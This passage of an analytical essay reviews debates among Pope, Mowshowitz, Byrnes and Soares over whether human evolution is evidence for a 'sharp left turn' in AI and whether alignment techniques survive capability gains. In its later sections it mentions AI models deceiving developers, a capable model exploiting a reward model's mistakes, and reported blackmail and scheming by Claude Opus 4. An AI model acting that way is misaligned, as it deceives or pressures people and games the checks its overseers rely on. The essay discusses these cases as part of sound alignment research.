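Research planning is a harder test. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But these results show no sign of the broad, improving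 judgment that Byrnes describes, even in models far better at mathematics than those of 2025.

Accumulation is the least certain part. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 does not learn from experience. Two years later, Byrnes described a similar limit in the models then available. A model could identify a mistake during a conversation, but this didn't permanently change its knowledge. The 2026 results don't show that this has changed. A new proof is a lasting addition to mathematics, but producing it need not make the model any better at the next one. Kavukcuoglu's remark was about AI helping to build successors, rather than one model that keeps learning. Discoveries can still accumulate when developers train later models on them, but then people remain part of the process.

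### Would autonomous learning arrive suddenly?

One commenter told Byrnes in 2023 that there was no particular reason to expect a leap. The commenter argued that developers hadn't worked hard on autonomous learning because human text was plentiful and training on text was cheaper. If the text ran out, they would switch to methods that already worked to some degree, perhaps with a moderate loss of efficiency. Current AI is inefficient in many ways, and the commenter saw no reason why fixing this particular inefficiency would cause a sudden jump.

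Byrnes replied by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a new AI experiment: reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word, or following promising leads, rereading confusing parts and stopping to think. Anyone would learn far more the second way. The commenter agreed, but said that the best way for a person to learn may not be the best way to train the AIs we have. The steady spread of reinforcement learning since then looks more like what the commenter described, though it hasn't yet produced the general ability Byrnes has in mind. Byrnes expects the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

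He also agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers another analogy. In it, a designer called Ev stands for the programmers, and what people learn during their lives stands for AI training. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago with a powerful learning algorithm and some drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. Ev tests them in Africa, then goes away until 2025. When Ev returns, people have much the same brains as before, but they have invented science, contraception and nuclear weapons with no outside help.

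The story leaves the slow genetic optimizer out of the comparison but keeps the transformation. Pope could still attribute the transformation to the moment when culture began to accumulate. Byrnes answers that the change wasn't a single step from no science to some science, and that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, the next surprise would be even bigger.

Ev's absence is the weak point of the analogy, since programmers can watch their systems much more closely. Byrnes accepts that this is an important difference. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from September 2025, suggests how researchers might measure it. The post uses "slack" for how far a learning process can go before outside feedback corrects it, and proposes counting the unsupervised steps between rewards, as in a long chain of thought. By that standard, a model that gets human feedback on every answer has little slack,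 while one that chooses its own data and changes how it learns could have a great deal. A commenter doubted that such a measurement would end the argument, because Soares's side couldn't infer from a low figure today how much freedom developers will give their systems later.

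## Does it follow that evolution is no evidence?

Even if both of Pope's premises are true, Mowshowitz rejects the inference that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress.

### The exploding cars

Pope defends the inference with a parable. Engineers are trying to build reliable cars, and so far no prototype can carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns that more powerful cars will tend to burst into flames. No prototype has done so, but an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., built cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc., and that its cars exploded because the clowns fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps.

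Pope argues that other car makers can learn almost nothing from this. They can avoid the explosions by not using landmines, and there is no general factor of "explodeyness" that threatens everyone who builds a car. Studying EVO-Inc. could mislead them. An engineer who looked at its crash data might put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire. Pope also rules out a lesson about management, because the clowns were neither greedy executives cutting corners nor optimists who underestimated the problem.

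Mowshowitz replied that we could learn something even from EVO-Inc. If major corporations used landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market, we would have reason to doubt that companies notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that this assumes the failures have a common cause, whereas the clowns fail for reasons that no human company shares. Pope is right about the parable as he wrote it, because Mowshowitz's version replaces the clowns with ordinary businesses.

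But the parable makes the inference look easier than it is, because a landmine explains an explosion completely, while there are doubts about what set off human progress. We are more like engineers who have found something on the wheel that is probably a landmine. If it isn't one, they have to go back to worrying about a fault that all powerful cars might have.

Mowshowitz also objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from historical cases, because the mechanism behind an old case rarely matches a new one exactly. One commenter defended the standard by comparing natural selection with elections. Natural selection doesn't usually favor traits for the good of a group, for reasons biologists understand. Elections between political parties choose between groups directly, so nobody should cite evolution to predict their results, even though both are selection processes. Pope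 added that most facts are not evidence about each other, just as the dust on his pillow is not evidence about North Korea's nuclear program. Mowshowitz accepted that example but thought that evolution and AI were much more closely related, and that differences in mechanism usually weaken a comparison without making it worthless.

### How much can the human jump tell us?

Pope's long comment restated the disagreement in terms of probabilities. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here the observation is the human jump, and the hypothesis is that optimization has a general tendency to produce sharp left turns. As Pope reads Soares, the jump was almost certain if the hypothesis is true and almost impossible if it is false. Pope thinks the way evolution wasted learning made the jump almost certain in either case.

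Bayes' rule gives the probability of *T* after seeing the jump:

*P(T | J) = P(J | T) P(T) / [P(J | T) P(T) + P(J | not T) P(not T)]*

The numbers here are only illustrative. The starting probability of a general tendency is 20%, and if there is one, the human jump had a 90% chance of happening.

| View of the human jump | Chance of the jump without a general tendency | Probability of a general tendency afterward |
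|---|---|---|
| Pope's explanation is certainly right | 0.90 | 20% |
| Pope's explanation is certainly wrong | 0.30 | 43% |
| 80% confidence in Pope's explanation | 0.78 | 22% |
| 50% confidence in Pope's explanation | 0.60 | 27% |

The 0.78 is the average of the first two rows, weighted by confidence (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). Someone who is 80% sure of Pope's explanation should therefore barely change their mind about AI. Even if the jump would have been impossible without either Pope's mechanism or a general tendency, the answer rises only to 24%.

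Claiming that evolution provides no evidence requires near-certainty about the mechanism, much more than claiming it provides little. Kulveit's doubts about the history therefore seriously undermine the title of Pope's essay, but they do less to undermine the practical advice to stop relying on evolution. Someone who thinks Pope's explanation is unlikely can still reasonably treat the jump as substantial evidence.

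Mowshowitz argued that evolution must be some evidence by imagining a different history. Suppose civilization had taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Surely we would worry less about AI. If a history without a sudden jump would have reassured us, the jump that did happen should worry us at least a little.

Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict almost all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. If it did exist, his expectations for AI would depend on the details. Mowshowitz didn't find the world so strange and thought he could write a novel set in it, perhaps with a culture that honored people for having many descendants. Another commenter warned that a world isn't plausible just because someone can write fiction about it.

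The thought experiment shows that the human jump is some evidence for a general tendency, but that evidence can still be tiny. Suppose the jump had a 99.9% chance of happening with a general tendency and a 99% chance without one. If we start with a 20% probability of a general tendency, seeing the jump raises that probability only to 20.1%, while not seeing the jump would lower it to about 2%. The two shifts can differ this much because the absence of a jump was so unlikely to begin with.

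The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read Pope's ban on citing evolution more broadly than Pope intended. He also agreed that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable rather than evolution. He thought people mention evolution because those mechanisms aren't obvious to most of them until they see the result. Pope acknowledged that evolution and AI development share some causes, but said the lessons that carry over are trivial.

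One of these is that a stronger optimizer running for more steps makes more progress. This implies that existing trends will continue in AI, but that there would be a sharp jump in human evolution, where culture suddenly put a vast amount of learning to use. Pope also objected to people who give up comparing evolution to SGD and compare it to the programmers instead, as Byrnes later did with Ev. He argued that programmers' reasons for choosing a training method have little in common with whatever led evolution to produce brains.

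Mowshowitz complained that Pope freely compares humans with AIs when the comparison is encouraging. Pope replied that brains and neural networks have more relevant causes in common. For example, people learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, so more efficient designs must exist. We can learn this from biology, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI's goals will be good.

### Condoms and genetic fitness

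The other half of the evolutionary argument concerns goals. It is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* summarizes the book's fourth chapter as arguing that evolution optimized us purely for reproductive fitness, yet we don't mind wearing condoms, so we have no reason to expect AI training to go any better.

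Pope had already given one answer in 2023. Developers worry that a system trained under one set of conditions will behave differently when it is used under another. Pope says humans aren't an example of this. An ancient forager and a modern office worker have similar brains, but each learned from birth in a different world. They are separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they want different things.

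Pope gives a second answer in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He points out that evolution couldn't directly reward our ancestors for caring about genetic fitness, or select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. By contrast, human values do appear in AI models' training data, and developers can penalize behavior they dislike.

The first answer did not reassure Mowshowitz, because developers will also keep training new AIs on new data and with new methods. If goals depend heavily on the details of training, they could change from one model to the next. Pope was baffled by this and asked where else an AI's goals could come from. Developers choose the data and the training conditions, so this dependence also gives them control over the goals.

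Pope has shown that the difference between our ancestors' behavior and ours doesn't cleanly match the difference between an AI's behavior in training and in use. It doesn't follow that developers know which training will produce which goals. The distinction between training and use is also unclear within a single human life. Someone who grows up without contraception may start using it soon after moving to a city. Pope can describe this as further training, since people never stop learning, but an AI that kept learning after its release could change in the same way.

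People also disagree about how far humans have strayed from genetic fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a later critique of the analogy, argues that most people do want a future full of people like themselves, and that drives unrelated to reproduction may have helped produce industry and a population explosion. A commenter replied that we can't measure the effect of those drives, but can easily see that people have far fewer children than they could. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues more narrowly that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. He adds a more controversial claim that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that we care about fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. A large human population doesn't refute that, because pursuing other goals can advance a goal for a while as a side effect.

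### What the book's authors say about the differences

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI training differs from natural selection in important ways. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, in their book's online supplement, recommends using biological analogies with care, but argues that the differences make friendly AI less likely.

Natural selection has to fit everything it builds into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which strongly favors simple solutions. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends, and a simple way to make them look that way was to make them really care about their friends. SGD adjusts every weight in a network directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without making the network care about anyone. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, suggests that empathy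 arose partly because our ancestors used their own brains as models of other people's. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use this way.

This is an argument about mechanisms, as Pope demanded, but it answers a different objection. It gives reasons to doubt that AI will acquire human kindness the way humans did. Neither page addresses Pope's claim that people are fresh training runs, or his explanation of the jump in human capabilities. Developers also aren't relying on AI to develop friendship by living in a tribe. They train it directly on examples and judgments of the behavior they want, though this leaves open whether the AI will care about what it has learned to do.

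The supplement can make that case without evolution. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...* imagines training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks, and any of these could lead it to paint the barn. A smarter version might find other ways to get what it prefers. If this argument works, the case loses very little without the evolutionary example. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts evolution as an illustration that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. It objects to using the example to estimate how likely this is in AI.

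*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that AI training is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because breeders have particular traits in mind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if people carefully bred humans for friendliness and kept checking the results, the process might keep working far beyond current human abilities. This suggestion is as speculative as the pessimistic version, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analogy.

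*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and argues that, now that we have trained AIs to study, even poor evidence about them should count for more than evolution does. It compares this to estimating war deaths. The history of past wars may be a reasonable guide to how many people will die in the next one, but it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine from that history when there is direct evidence about that war.

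### Do alignment techniques survive better AI?

Pope also wanted to rely on direct evidence. He reasoned that if AIs speed up AI research, they will mostly do what human researchers do, only faster. We can therefore ask whether capability advances made by human researchers have broken existing alignment techniques.

Pope listed eight techniques and eleven advances, which makes 88 pairs. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites text according to written principles and then trains on it. The advances include better ways of dividing computing power between model size and data, and RETRO, a design that lets a model look up text. Pope expected no catastrophic interference within any pair.

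Pope expected some interference with alignment techniques. Switching to RETRO might disrupt the settings developers had found for human feedback, and its lookup system would be one more thing to monitor. He thought ordinary engineering could solve such problems, especially since the people behind these advances hadn't tried to keep alignment techniques working. He made an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because these may need rebuilding for each new design.

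Pope considered AIs that refine their own training data riskier, because data shapes a model's values much more than its design does. He still thought the risk was manageable. Models already train on a huge variety of internet text, and if much of it badly disrupted alignment, current techniques wouldn't work. He was less sure about the long-term effects of training each model on the outputs of earlier ones.

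All this was a forecast based on Pope's knowledge of the field, and he called for experiments to check it. Researchers could pick one technique and one advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the technique became less effective. Such experiments would test compatibility well, but they wouldn't cover the kind of change Soares has in mind, such as a model suddenly gaining the ability to outwit the people testing it. None of the eleven advances on Pope's list produces a change like that, and most of them make training cheaper or more stable.

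Mowshowitz made a similar complaint. He agreed it was good news that current techniques worked on current systems, but he expected them to fail as abilities grew. He argued that dismissing this prediction because the techniques work now assumes that alignment is easy. Pope emphatically denied making such a general argument. He said he was asking only whether AIs doing AI research would by itself cause misalignment, and that there might still be other causes. Mowshowitz apologized for the misreading but asked why Pope had analyzed those pairs if not to suggest that alignment would keep working. Pope had described the lack of interference as a trend he was extrapolating. His claim is narrower than "alignment is easy", but it still requires future advances to resemble past ones in the respects that matter.

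One commenter had found that more capable models were easier to work with in almost every way. Another replied that this would stop being true if a model were deceiving its developers, and also described a more ordinary failure. Developers often train a model to score well with a second model that imitates human judgments. A more capable model may be better at finding the second model's mistakes, so the same amount of training can leave it worse than a weaker one. If developers notice the problem, stopping the training earlier would probably help, which is the sort of ordinary engineering Pope expected.

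Noticing an AI's real motives may be the hard part. In the book's supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* points out that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with stranger motives would both be helpful in typical cases. It recommends looking at unusual cases, and cites blackmail and scheming by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The experiments Pope proposed would have to deal with this. Suppose researchers combine a capability advance with human feedback and find that the model's answers are as good as before. Human feedback may still work as intended, or the model may have become better at working out what its judges want. Ordinary test questions can't distinguish the two, so the researchers would need situations in which pleasing the judges and serving the user require different behavior. A good result there would support Pope's forecast much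 more strongly than a list of compatible pairs, though it couldn't guarantee that a far more capable model would behave the same way.
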